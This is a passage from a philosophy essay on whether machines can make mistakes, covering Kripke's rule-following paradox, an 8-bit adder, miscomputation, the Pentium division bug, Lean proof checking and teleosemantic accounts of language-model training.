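|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output: 44 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the 64 column, 1 plus 1 gives 0 and a carry. In the 128 column, 1 plus 0 plus that carry gives 0 and another carry. This carry is worth 256, but there is no ninth column, so the adder outputs 300 − 256, which is 44.

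We can describe the adder as performing addition and getting it wrong whenever the sum is more than 255. We can equally describe it as performing addition modulo 256, which means adding the numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 256. Under the first description, the adder is wrong for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, while under the second, 44 is correct and so is every other output. The descriptions differ only in which outputs are mistakes. Both imply the same voltage on every wire for every pair of inputs, so no measurement of the circuit could favour one over the other.

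Both descriptions have practical uses. If a warehouse receives 200 crates and then 100 more, a record of 44 crates is wrong. But suppose an engineer divides a full turn of a wheel into 256 steps. If the wheel turns 200 steps and then 100 more, it stops 44 steps past its starting point, and 44 is the position she wants.

Some adders have a ninth output wire for the last carry. We can't tell from this wire that the circuit is for addition, because a high voltage on it could stand for 256, serve as a warning, or go unused by the rest of the computer. To decide which, we would have to look beyond the adder.

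A third description changes what the wires stand for. Programmers often count the leftmost digit as −128 instead of 128, so that the eight wires represent numbers from −128 to 127. The pattern for 200 then stands for −56, and the adder's output of 44 is correct, since −56 + 100 = 44. But its output for 100 + 100 is now wrong, because the pattern that used to stand for 200 stands for −56. Burgess allows for such cases when he remarks that, strictly speaking, a device malfunctions only relative to a program *and* a way of construing the device as running it.

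Kripke often described the difficulty as the problem of how a finite mind can give itself rules for infinitely many cases. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, thinks finiteness is not the source of the difficulty, because a mind that follows a rule needs only a process it can continue, not an infinite list of answers. The adder supports her view, since we can write out its finite table of inputs and outputs in full and still cannot tell from it whether 44 is a mistake. Kripke seems to have partly conceded the point in a footnote where, according to Lawson, he says that the sceptic could give a non-standard interpretation even to an infinite addition table in someone's mind.

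Kripke claims less than the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, so that a rock could count as running any such program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's proof fails. An adder's wiring rules out an enormous number of descriptions, and a rock may not be an adder at all. Kripke can agree with Chalmers because his own argument requires only that more than one description remains and that the remaining descriptions differ on what is correct.

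We also can't avoid the problem by saying that the circuit computes its table of voltages. If a fault holds the leftmost output wire at 1, the adder will put out 172 for 200 and 100. The faulty circuit perfectly matches a complete table of its own. We would need a reason to judge it by the old table instead of the new one, and the circuit's present state does not provide one.

### Kripke's case against functionalism

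Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes. In an early version of functionalism, which Putnam proposed in 1967 and later abandoned, mental states are like the states of a program. Putnam suggested that two creatures made of different materials could share a mental state, just as a mechanical adder and an electronic adder both carry 1, the first by turning a gear and the second by sending a pulse.

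Kripke first criticised this theory in a long footnote to the 1982 book and expanded on it in his 1984 lectures. If multiplying in one's head consists in running a certain program, there must be a fact about which program the brain is running. But brains are finite and make mistakes, so their outputs do not perfectly match any multiplication program. The functionalist will treat the mistakes as malfunctions, but this assumes a choice of which program the brain is meant to run. For a computer, the designer's intentions settle that choice. Nobody designed the brain, and Burgess adds that if a god did, we have not been told which program the god intended. The facts about the brain therefore do not determine whether its owner is multiplying or nultiplying.

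Kripke attacked functionalism's account of calculation, which seemed to be the strongest part of the theory, whereas critics usually object that a causal role leaves out how pain feels. If his argument works, comparing minds to computers explains less than it appears to, because an account of what a computer computes already refers to somebody's intentions.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the usual definition of physical computation needs only a small and natural addition to escape the charge of circularity. For the adder, such an addition might specify a range of voltages and temperatures in purely physical terms and say that, within that range, the circuit computes whatever function matches its behaviour. This may well be enough for a science of computation. But it counts 44 as right only because we chose the function to match the circuit's output,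 and that does not decide whether the adder should have put out 300. For step 4, Stabler would need to show that the function that matches the circuit's behaviour is also the one we should judge it by.

Burgess has a different doubt, about whether Kripke's argument applies to later functionalists. Most of them do not identify mental states with states of a program. David Lewis, for example, started from everyday beliefs about the mind, such as that injuries typically cause pain, and defined pain as the state that plays the role these beliefs describe. Kripke thought his argument carried over to such theories, but Burgess cannot see how, since an argument about the gap between an ideal program and a real device has no obvious bearing on a theory that does not involve programs. A Kripkean could object that someone has to say which cases are the exceptions to "typically", but that would be a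 new argument.

### What the machine would do under ideal conditions

A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, including ones that never arise, so a sugar cube that never touches water is still soluble. Many philosophers have looked to dispositions for the fact that the sceptic says is missing. On their view, a speaker means plus if she is disposed to answer with sums, and a calculator computes plus if it would show sums.

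The simplest dispositional account fails because people and machines can be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 for 19 + 19. If his dispositions alone determine what he means by "+", he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer.

Dispositionalists usually respond that only dispositions under ideal conditions count. This is reasonable for dispositions in general, since a fragile glass doesn't break when packed in foam. Simon Blackburn extends the idea to numbers too large for anyone to add. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it arrived. Similarly, a speaker may be disposed to give the sum of numbers she won't live long enough to read. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri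 and still be the same kind of glass, whereas the speaker would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude that she has the potential to be world champion.

Kripke objects that the appeal to ideal conditions already assumes what the person means. Someone who means plus would give the sum if she never tired or ran out of memory, but someone who means quus would give 5 in the same conditions. The same problem arises for the adder. If we treat the circuit as an adder, we idealise it by imagining a ninth column, and it gives 300. If we treat it as a device for addition modulo 256, we keep the eight columns and imagine only that nothing ever breaks, and it gives 44. We can't choose between these idealisations without deciding what the circuit is supposed to do, so this version of dispositionalism assumes the standard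 of correctness it was meant to explain.

Kripke's critics and defenders tend to assume that following a rule must consist in being disposed to conform to it. Yamada, in *Rule Following*, questions this assumption, which underlies the problem of error. Yamada considers the proposal that someone follows the rule "if C, do A" if she would do A whenever she had an experience as of C. This proposal allows for mistakes without appealing to ideal conditions. If she misreads 68 + 57 as 63 + 57 and answers 120, she has followed the rule but failed to conform to it. Yamada admits that the proposal is inadequate as it stands and offers it only to show that dispositions can leave room for error. It would not help with Smith, who reads the numbers correctly and then forgets to carry. To apply to a machine, it would also need an internal state that represents C, and a state can represent C wrongly only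 if it already has a standard of correctness.

### Warren's composite dispositions

Jared Warren's "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020) contains the most developed version of dispositionalism. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Kripke's version of Wittgenstein.) Warren deals separately with the size of numbers and with error. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains Warren's treatment of size with an example. Few people can give the sum of 1,091 and 2,906 at once, but most can reach 3,997 by adding 1 to 6, then 0 to 9, and so on. Warren calls this a complex disposition. Nobody would live to finish adding numbers with billions of digits, but a person is still disposed to carry out the step for any given column. Together, these dispositions would produce the sum. Warren calls this a composite disposition and says that having it is enough.

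This is a good answer to the objection from finitude. It attributes to the speaker only abilities that she has and does not require a brain the size of the universe. It also suits machines, because an adder is a row of identical circuits that engineers can extend to any length. But the carry dropped after the eighth column is as much a part of the 8-bit adder's workings as the carries that pass between columns. The dispositions of the eight columns, linked as they actually are, compose into addition modulo 256. They compose into ordinary addition only if we link them to columns that the circuit doesn't have. Warren recognises that his answer to finitude depends on a solution to the problem of error.

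He lays down three conditions to account for error, which Berg (2025) sets out in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*. A situation is *normal* if nothing interferes with the speaker's general cognitive functioning. Her disposition is *general* if she gives the same answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind. It is *stable* if the proportion of other answers tends to zero as she makes more independent attempts. She means addition by "+" if her disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable over normal situations. Someone who is usually right about 68 + 57 but says 115 when drunk has therefore made a mistake.

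None of the conditions mentions meaning or correctness, so they are harder to attack than an appeal to ideal conditions. Guardo thinks they still don't answer the main question of why these dispositions should count and not others. The speaker is disposed to answer one way when sober and another when drunk, just as an adder has one set of dispositions at room temperature and another when it overheats. The dispositionalist can't say that the sober dispositions count because they give the right answers, since the theory was supposed to explain what makes an answer right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditions are also consistent with the speaker meaning some quus-like function and steadily getting it wrong.

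Berg attacks the stability condition with an operation he calls temporal quadding. Someone who quadds temporally follows quus on every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and adds on the rest. Primes become rarer as one counts higher, falling from a quarter of the first hundred whole numbers to less than 8 per cent of the first million. So if a speaker always answers 125, the proportion of her answers that conflict with temporal quadding tends to zero, and stability cannot show that she was adding. Warren might reply that temporal quadding is not a function of the two numbers, since it also depends on how many times the speaker has tried. But then he would be excluding it because it is a strange thing to mean, and no longer because of the speaker's dispositions.

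Warren determines what counts as interference by appealing to the situations in which the speaker's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Oxygen affects her answers but does not interfere with them, because her species evolved in air that contains it. Berg is unsure how persuasive this is. If it works, it relies on the past, so two adders with the same wiring could have different normal conditions because their histories differ. The best answer to the charge of presupposing a standard therefore takes the standard from outside the machine's present workings, which step 4 allows.

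### Simpler and more natural functions

Kripke objected to the suggestion that a speaker means the simplest function that her answers approximate, which might seem to rule out quus as contrived. He said that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpretation, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about that measure.

In 1983, Lewis proposed a difference between adding and quadding that does not depend on human judgement. He held that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really are alike. All cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, since quadding involves either doing one thing with small numbers or doing another with large ones. Lewis called it "worse by a disjunction", and so a less eligible thing to mean. Burgess compares the idea to cutting a diamond.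 The cutter's hammer touches only a small part of the surface, but the crystal splits along a plane that was already there, and this plane then determines whether any further taps are in the right place. Burgess gives no argument against Lewis's proposal, saying that he can respond only with an incredulous stare.

Lewis's reply does not assume the standard it is meant to supply, because if some functions are more natural than others, they are so whatever anybody intends. Speakers usually know what they mean without working it out from facts about naturalness, and it is hard to see how they could if Lewis were right. This objection does not apply to a calculator, which doesn't have to know what it computes. Boghossian raises another objection that applies to both people and machines. Lewis introduced natural properties to explain similarity and the laws of nature, and Boghossian sees no notion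 of naturalness that would cover mathematical functions as well.

Even if there is one, Lewis needs to say how naturalness weighs against fit. If a machine computes the most natural function that fits *all* its outputs, it can never be wrong, because any apparent error would help determine which function it computes. If the function need not fit every output, he needs to say how many exceptions are allowed. The adder is a hard case because both candidates are fairly natural. Addition modulo 256 fits every output and treats all numbers alike, as a clock face treats the hours. Ordinary addition may be more natural, but it fits only about half the outputs. Lewis's principle gives a reason to deny that an ordinary calculator computes quus, but it does not settle whether the adder's output of 44 is a mistake.

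Naturalness is not a feature of a machine's workings. On Lewis's view, an output is right because of the machine's behaviour together with facts about which functions are natural, and those facts would be the same if the machine had never existed. His reply is therefore compatible with the wording of the weak claim, but it is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. A standard based on naturalness would apply even to a computer that fell from the sky, with no designer, user or history to supply one, and it would be hard to say whose standard it was if not the machine's own.

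## The view that designers and users supply the standard

Kripke had to imagine a computer that fell from the sky because people usually know what a computer is for. On one natural view, this knowledge is enough to judge the computer's output. An output is right if it is what the designers meant the machine to produce or what its users need from it, and wrong otherwise. This view is compatible with the weak claim, since designers and users are not part of the machine's workings.

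### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950) thought that the objection "machines cannot make mistakes" confuses two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine produces a false statement, which it can do only if its output signals have a meaning. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" makes an error of conclusion each time, even if every part works as designed.

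Philosophers like to discuss abstract machines, which cannot physically break down. Turing agreed that these never make errors of functioning, but only because we define them that way. A machine can still make errors of conclusion. If it generalises from observations, as scientists do, we should expect some of its results to be false even when it is working properly.

A true answer can even be an error of functioning. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Perfect arithmetic would give the machine away, so its programmers would have it make occasional mistakes. Turing says a mechanical fault would probably lead the machine to choose an unsuitable mistake. If the program calls for 115 as the answer to 68 + 57, but a loose wire makes the machine type 125, the machine has malfunctioned even though its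 answer is true.

Turing did not say who has to give a machine's output its meaning. He came closest when he asked whether a machine's operations have a subject matter. He thought that talk of a subject matter does seem to mean something, "at least to the people who deal with it". For example, if a machine is solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, we are tempted to call the equation its subject matter. He left open whether this could mean anything to the machine.

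Turing (1947), in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, had already discussed the saying that computing machines can only do what people instruct them to do. He accepted this in the sense that a machine that does anything else has made a mistake, which makes the instructions the standard. Later in the lecture he used a different standard. Logicians had shown that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer, whereas, according to the objection, a mathematician would search for new methods until he found one that worked.

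Turing replied that we could have the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try out new methods, and we give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

The wrong answers of such a machine would be part of its design, so we could not detect them by comparing its behavior with that design. They would be wrong because its output means "provable" and the formula is not provable. The designers decide what the output means, but whether the formula is provable does not depend on them.

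### Whose mistake a miscomputation is

Turing's distinction is hard to apply to a machine that has sound parts and a faulty design. Philosophers now call such cases "miscomputation", which roughly means computing something other than what one is supposed to compute. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, lists five kinds that Gualtiero Piccinini distinguished. A computation may be wrong relative to what the designer intended, the designer's blueprint, or what the manufacturer built. It may also be wrong because someone programmed the machine incorrectly or used it incorrectly. People twice asked Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, about an extreme form of incorrect use. They wanted to know whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures.

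Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, treats some miscomputations as malfunctions of the system and the rest as results of mistakes by a designer, programmer or user. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, also hold that malfunction is only one type of miscomputation. According to Dewhurst, they add that the system itself can make only errors of functioning, and that errors of design are somebody else's.

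Dewhurst argues that errors of functioning are not the machine's own either, at least not as errors in computing. An AND gate is a circuit with two inputs that should give a high voltage only if both inputs are high. In one such gate, a high input is 5 volts, a low input is 0, and the output is high when the inputs add up to more than 7.5 volts. If wear lowers this threshold to 2.5 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate does what engineers expect of an OR gate. Dewhurst agrees that the component has malfunctioned, but he holds that it computes correctly, because the only rule it ever followed was the one embodied in its physical structure, and it now follows a new one.

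The word "correctly" doesn't apply if the rule is whatever the gate's present structure makes it do, because no output could break that rule. Dewhurst has good grounds for saying that the worn gate's structure does not make its output wrong, but for the same reason it doesn't make the output right either. His argument therefore supports the weak claim but does not show that the gate has a standard of its own.

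In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) avoids this difficulty by separating what a system computes from what it ought to compute. The system's internal structure alone determines what it computes, while what it ought to compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions. The system miscomputes when the two differ. The worn gate therefore computes one function and ought to compute another. If the power fails and the gate gives no output, it has not miscomputed, because miscomputing requires computing some function.

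Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, and objects mainly to the word. More importantly, neither philosopher finds an "ought" inside the machine. Even the difference between AND and OR is partly a matter of convention. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2024) points out that a circuit can compute a different function if we reverse the mapping from its voltages to digits. If a high voltage stands for 0 and a low one for 1, a working AND gate outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it acts as an OR gate.

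The outside source of the standard need not be a designer. Nobody designed Wittgenstein's accidental calculating machine, but an office that found it and used it to work out wages would have every reason to call some of its outputs wrong. Tucker also mentions evolution, and Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, appeals to natural purposes to distinguish correct computation from miscomputation in systems that nobody designed. On all these accounts, an error still requires something besides the machine's present structure.

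Designers and users can also intend different things for the same device. The joke shop ordered calculators that show 5 for 68 + 57, but a customer might buy one to do her accounts. Tucker allows that a device may miscompute relative to one person's intentions and not relative to another's. On that account, the display of 5 is right for the shop and wrong for the customer, and there is no further fact about whether it is really right or wrong.

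People cannot give a device any function they like just by intending it. Tucker, following Piccinini, notes that a rock can become a paperweight if somebody uses it as one, but nobody can give it the function of running the video game Minecraft.

It can also be unclear what the designers intended. Petricek (2015), in *Miscomputation in Software Development*, observes that the idea of a malfunction relies on a specification outside the program's code, and that large software systems rarely have a full one. Programmers still find plenty of errors in these systems, because much of what people want from software is obvious without a document. Nobody needs a specification to know that a word processor should not delete the user's chapter. But in some cases nobody wrote down or even considered what the program should do, and users want different things. Someone who holds this view should probably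 accept that in such cases the output is neither right nor wrong.

### A faulty division and a correct sum

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that a computer with Intel's Pentium processor was making errors in division. The best-known example is 4195835 ÷ 3145727. The answer is 1.33382045 to eight decimal places, but the processor gave 1.33373907. Multiplying the processor's answer by 3145727 gives a number 256 too small.

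The Pentium worked out a quotient in steps, much as in long division, but it took each digit from a table built into the chip. Five cells of the table that should have held 2 held 0. When a division reached one of these cells, the chip used the wrong digit, and the later steps could not correct the error. Intel blamed a script that had left out some entries when its engineers transferred the table to the hardware.

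No component had failed, so this was not an ordinary error of functioning. The chip matched the layout that went to the factory but not the table the engineers had worked out, so whether it departed from its blueprint depends on which of the two we call the blueprint. The case is also awkward for Piccinini, who holds, as Tucker reports it, that people's intentions can give a device the function of computing something only if that device, or a properly functioning device of the same kind, can compute it. None of the affected chips could do this division, so to say they had the function of doing it, Piccinini would have to count the corrected chips Intel made later as devices of the same kind.

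In practice, hardly anyone doubted that the answer was wrong. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the fault once in 27,000 years, and IBM put it at once in 24 days, but neither company suggested that 1.33373907 might be correct. The view that designers and users supply the standard explains this agreement, because Intel built the chip to divide and its customers bought it to divide. Presumably nobody at Intel had ever thought about this pair of numbers. The engineers intended division, and arithmetic determined the answer. (Kripke's sceptic would ask how their intention could reach a case they had never considered, a question that arises for anyone who means anything.)

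The sum 0.1 + 0.2 raises a different problem, because a computer that meets its specification will give a result that differs from the arithmetical answer. In many programming languages the result is 0.30000000000000004. Computers usually store such numbers in a 64-bit format defined by the engineering standard IEEE 754. A tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, so the computer stores the nearest number the format allows, which is slightly more than a tenth. The number it stores for 0.2 is also slightly too large.

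The exact sum of these two stored numbers is halfway between two neighbouring numbers in the format, roughly 0.29999999999999999 and 0.30000000000000004. The standard's usual rule for ties is to choose the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the larger one. The smaller one is closer to 0.3, but a processor that returned it would violate the standard, and its maker would have to correct it.

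If we read the display as a statement of ordinary arithmetic, it is false, and the machine has made an error of conclusion without any error of functioning. Whether any person has made a mistake depends on how the result is used. It is off by less than one part in a quadrillion, which makes no difference to a physicist measuring a rod. But a programmer might have the computer release a payment only if 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3. The test will fail, and the mistake is hers, because she should have used a format that stores tenths exactly.

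### What makes a proof checker's verdict correct

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

A proof in Lean starts with a precise statement of the theorem and derives it by rules that Lean's developers set. A fairly small program, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows the rules and accepts or rejects the proof. The kernel resembles the "human calculating machine" that Wittgenstein imagined, which nodded after every correct inference and shook its head at a mistake. It also makes it less risky to rely on Turing's fallible mathematician, because the search for a proof may involve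 any amount of guessing, while the kernel only has to check the steps it receives.

The kernel's acceptance of a proof is correct if the text is a derivation of the stated theorem under the rules. The kernel's behaviour can't settle whether it is. If a programming error made the kernel accept a step that the rules forbid, the proof would still be invalid, and the developers would repair the kernel and withdraw the verdict. A hardware fault could have the same effect. To guard against such errors, people can run the proof through a second checker, written independently from the same rules. Running the same kernel again would repeat a programming error, just as a second copy of a newspaper repeats the mistakes in the first, but two independent programs are unlikely to share a slip. Both could still be wrong, so their agreement is evidence that the derivation is valid but doesn't make it valid.

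The standard comes from the designers in the sense that people chose the rules, but a proof can still surprise them because they did not choose which theorems follow. This makes the view more plausible than it might first appear. If designers had to intend each correct output in advance, they could never learn anything new from a machine and would have little reason to build a proof checker.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and its developers defined subtraction on them to give 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative. Lean therefore accepts a proof that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5. Given the definition, the statement is true and the verdict is correct. Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will think the computer has proved something false.

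A more elaborate definition could mislead an expert in the same way. If a formal statement differs subtly from a famous conjecture, the kernel may correctly accept the proof while a headline announcing that the conjecture has been proved is wrong. Somebody has to compare the definitions with what mathematicians mean by the words, and the standard for that comparison comes from mathematical practice rather than from any of the programs.

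### Whether borrowed correctness is enough

On this view, a machine's outputs have a standard of correctness, but it comes from the people who design and use the machine. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of those who program and use them. In the terms of the opening section, it is derived. Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters, which he could not read. People outside might take the characters he handed back for sensible answers to their questions. The characters would mean something to those people, but he would not come to understand them by following the instructions.

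Dretske reached a similar conclusion in *Machines and the Mental* (1985), where he denied that computers even add. For a system to add, he thought, its symbols must mean something to the system itself, and that meaning must help explain what the system does with them. The 8-bit adder fails this test. A programmer can decide that the pattern for 200 now stands for −56 without changing any voltage in the circuit. The meaning she assigns explains why she wired the adder into her computer, but not why the adder responds to the pattern as it does.

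Plough's *Computers Can’t Do Math* (2024) applies this conclusion to everyday computing. It compares a computer with a book, which can contain its author's memories but does not remember anything, and quotes the philosopher James Ross, who wrote that a machine "adds the way puppets walk". As further evidence, the essay notes that a computer using a common 32-bit number format cannot correctly add 1 to 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. This example gives the conclusion little support, because the conclusion depends on where a machine's symbols get their meaning, not on which numbers it can store. The same computer can store 16,777,217 in a different format, but doing so would bring it no closer to adding in Dretske's sense.

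For many purposes, this objection makes no practical difference. Intel set aside 475 million dollars to deal with the Pentium fault, mostly to replace chips, without needing to settle whether a chip can think about division. An engineer who tests a processor needs to know what its output should be, and an accountant needs to know whether the total is right. Even if the standard is borrowed, once Intel has sold a chip for dividing, neither the company nor its customers can make 1.33373907 the right answer by agreeing to accept it. If a customer works out the quotient by hand and gets a different answer from a corrected chip, she is probably wrong.

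Piccinini has another reason to think that the objection does not cover every kind of machine error. He holds that computation does not presuppose representation, so a machine can compute, and miscompute, even if its states are not about anything. If he is right, the worn AND gate has still gone wrong even if Searle and Dretske are correct about meaning. But this applies only to errors of functioning, because a state must have content to be false, and on the designer-and-user view all of a machine's content comes from people.

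Neither Searle nor Dretske establishes the strong claim. Searle thought that human beings are biological machines, and he accepted that an artificial machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied that running a program could be enough. Dretske's test concerns how a symbol's meaning affects what a system does, and a machine might pass it if its symbols got their meaning from something other than a programmer's decision. Their arguments show that a machine does not acquire a standard of its own merely because somebody designed it or uses it.

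The designer's authority also weakens as a machine depends less on what the designer put into it. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Turing imagined a machine that alters its own instructions until nobody would recognise them. It might still produce the results people wanted when they set it up, but by methods none of them had foreseen. He compared it to a pupil who goes well beyond what his teacher taught him. We could still judge the machine by whether it produced those results, but no blueprint would show what a method it had developed itself was for. To find that out, we would have to look at how the machine came to have the method.

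## The view that selection or training supplies the standard

A heart can fail to do what it is supposed to do, even though nobody designed it. On a widely held theory in the philosophy of biology, hearts are supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function. Hearts also make a noise, but this is a side effect because it does not explain why there are still hearts.

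Teleosemantics extends this idea from organs to signals and thoughts. On this view, an internal state is about flies if evolution or learning kept it because it carried information about flies, and it misrepresents if it occurs when no fly is there. Since the standard comes from history and not from how the system works now, a teleosemanticist can accept the weak claim. But the history is the system's own, which is a reason to doubt the strong claim.

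### Millikan's reply to Kripke

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, rejects the claim of Kripke's sceptic that no fact settles which rule a speaker means to follow. She agrees with Kripke that the speaker's dispositions cannot settle this, but she thinks the speaker's purpose can. Someone who means to add has adding as her purpose, and her answer is wrong if it does not achieve that purpose.

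A speaker might state her purpose to herself, but Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret the statement. Millikan concludes that some purposes must guide us without our stating them, and she takes these to be biological purposes, like those of the heart or the blink reflex.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He turns away from the female and accelerates along a line that will intercept her. Females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second, so geometry determines how far he must turn. The turn equals the angle of the female's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, he must turn 130 degrees.

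The fly almost certainly has no statement of this rule inside him. But he has the mechanism that produces these turns because such turns brought his ancestors to females, so for Millikan, conforming to the rule is one of his biological purposes. If the wind blows a fly onto the right course, he conforms only by accident. A blind fly cannot conform at all, but he still has the purpose, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with him.

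Millikan then invents a "quoverfly" rule to match quus. Suppose that no female's image ever crossed a male's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in a certain direction. The quoverfly rule requires the male to do nothing at those speeds and is otherwise the same as the hoverfly rule, so both fit every successful chase in history. Millikan replies that the extra clause does not help explain those successes, just as the colour of a red, fur-lined coat does not help explain why it keeps its owner warm. She gives the same answer if every hoverfly has a blind spot at those speeds. Their dispositions would then fit the quoverfly rule perfectly, but their ancestors still reproduced by conforming to the hoverfly rule.

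This is a better answer to the problem of error than an appeal to ideal conditions, because history determines what counts as normal without anyone first deciding what the fly ought to do. But Millikan admits that she assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like those in the quoverfly rule. Lewis made much the same assumption, and Kripke's sceptic would not grant it. Millikan's assumption is easier to accept than Lewis's because it concerns angles and speeds, whereas Boghossian doubted whether naturalness extends to mathematical functions.

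Nobody inherits a mechanism for adding 68 and 57, so Millikan also needs purposes that an individual can learn. A rat that falls ill after eating will later avoid anything with the same taste. If it ate soap, it acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The new purpose follows from an inherited rule together with what happened to this rat. It exists even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness, so an animal can have a standard that does it no good. Millikan thinks most of the rules people follow in using language are also learned purposes. But the inherited rule that would give a child the purpose of adding rather than quadding is much harder to state than the rat's.

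### From malfunction to falsehood

Teleosemantics needs more than a failure of function to explain error, because a failing heart malfunctions without misrepresenting anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the usual further conditions: a representation carries information about the world, has the function of carrying it, and guides behaviour because it carries it. The paper's example is neurons in the visual cortex that evolution kept because they detect edges. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, physics explains the firing as completely as it explains a correct response. But the neuron has malfunctioned, and because its function is to carry information about edges, it has also misrepresented the scene.

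Tyler Burge objected that a practical failure is different from a falsehood. An animal's predator alarm shows how teleosemantics can separate them. A false alarm wastes a little energy, while a missed predator may kill the animal, so natural selection favours an alarm system that goes off too often. Most of the alarms might be false even though the system works as it should, because it persisted thanks to the few occasions when a predator was there. Burge could still object that the theory lets usefulness decide what the alarm means, but he could not say that it treats every falsehood as a breakdown.

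Dretske gave learning a larger role than Millikan did. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he contrasted a thermostat with an animal that learns. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and it controls the furnace because an engineer noticed this and connected the two. Suppose a young bird has an internal state that occurs when it sees a striped caterpillar, and these caterpillars taste foul. After a few bad meals, the state makes the bird turn away. The state gained this control because it indicated striped caterpillars, with no engineer involved. From then on, its function is to indicate them, and it can occur in error. This meets the test that the 8-bit adder failed, since what the state indicates helps explain what it does.

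Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), allows for more kinds of history and more ways of carrying information. A state can get its function from evolution, from learning, or from helping an individual organism stay alive. It can carry information by correlating with something, as the bird's state does, or by forming part of a structure that matches the world, as a map does. The relation that explains how the system manages its task determines the state's content. Philosophers can apply this version to artificial networks most easily, because it requires neither genes nor offspring.

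### How training could give a network functions

The psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry would lead only to more characters, never to anything the characters stand for. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but a model that learns only from text seems to have the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

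"Grounding" can mean many things, including linking words to one another or to sensory images. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it stands for, matters here. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of their paper, sets two conditions for it. A state must have a suitable causal and informational connection with what it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying information about that thing.

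The connection is fairly easy to find. People write about rivers because there are rivers, so the training text carries information about rivers. The route is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned of it from others.

A language model's function is harder to identify. In pre-training, the first stage of training, its predictions only have to match existing text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting text the model's proximate function. They think the model may also have an ultimate function that it fulfils by predicting text, as the hoverfly catches females by turning through the right angle.

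Their main argument concerns the later stages of training. Suppose judges compare thousands of pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one in each, such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" over "The Danube flows into the Baltic". Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that help to produce true answers gain influence over the output because they carry information about rivers and other things in the world. If one of these states later leads the model to write "Baltic", it has failed to do what training selected it to do.

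If changes in a single bird's brain can give its states functions, as in Dretske's example, changes in a single network's weights presumably can too. This is a reply to the objection that training selects nothing because it alters one network, whereas evolution works on a population. Coelho Mollo and Millière do concede that training is less clearly a case of selection than of learning.

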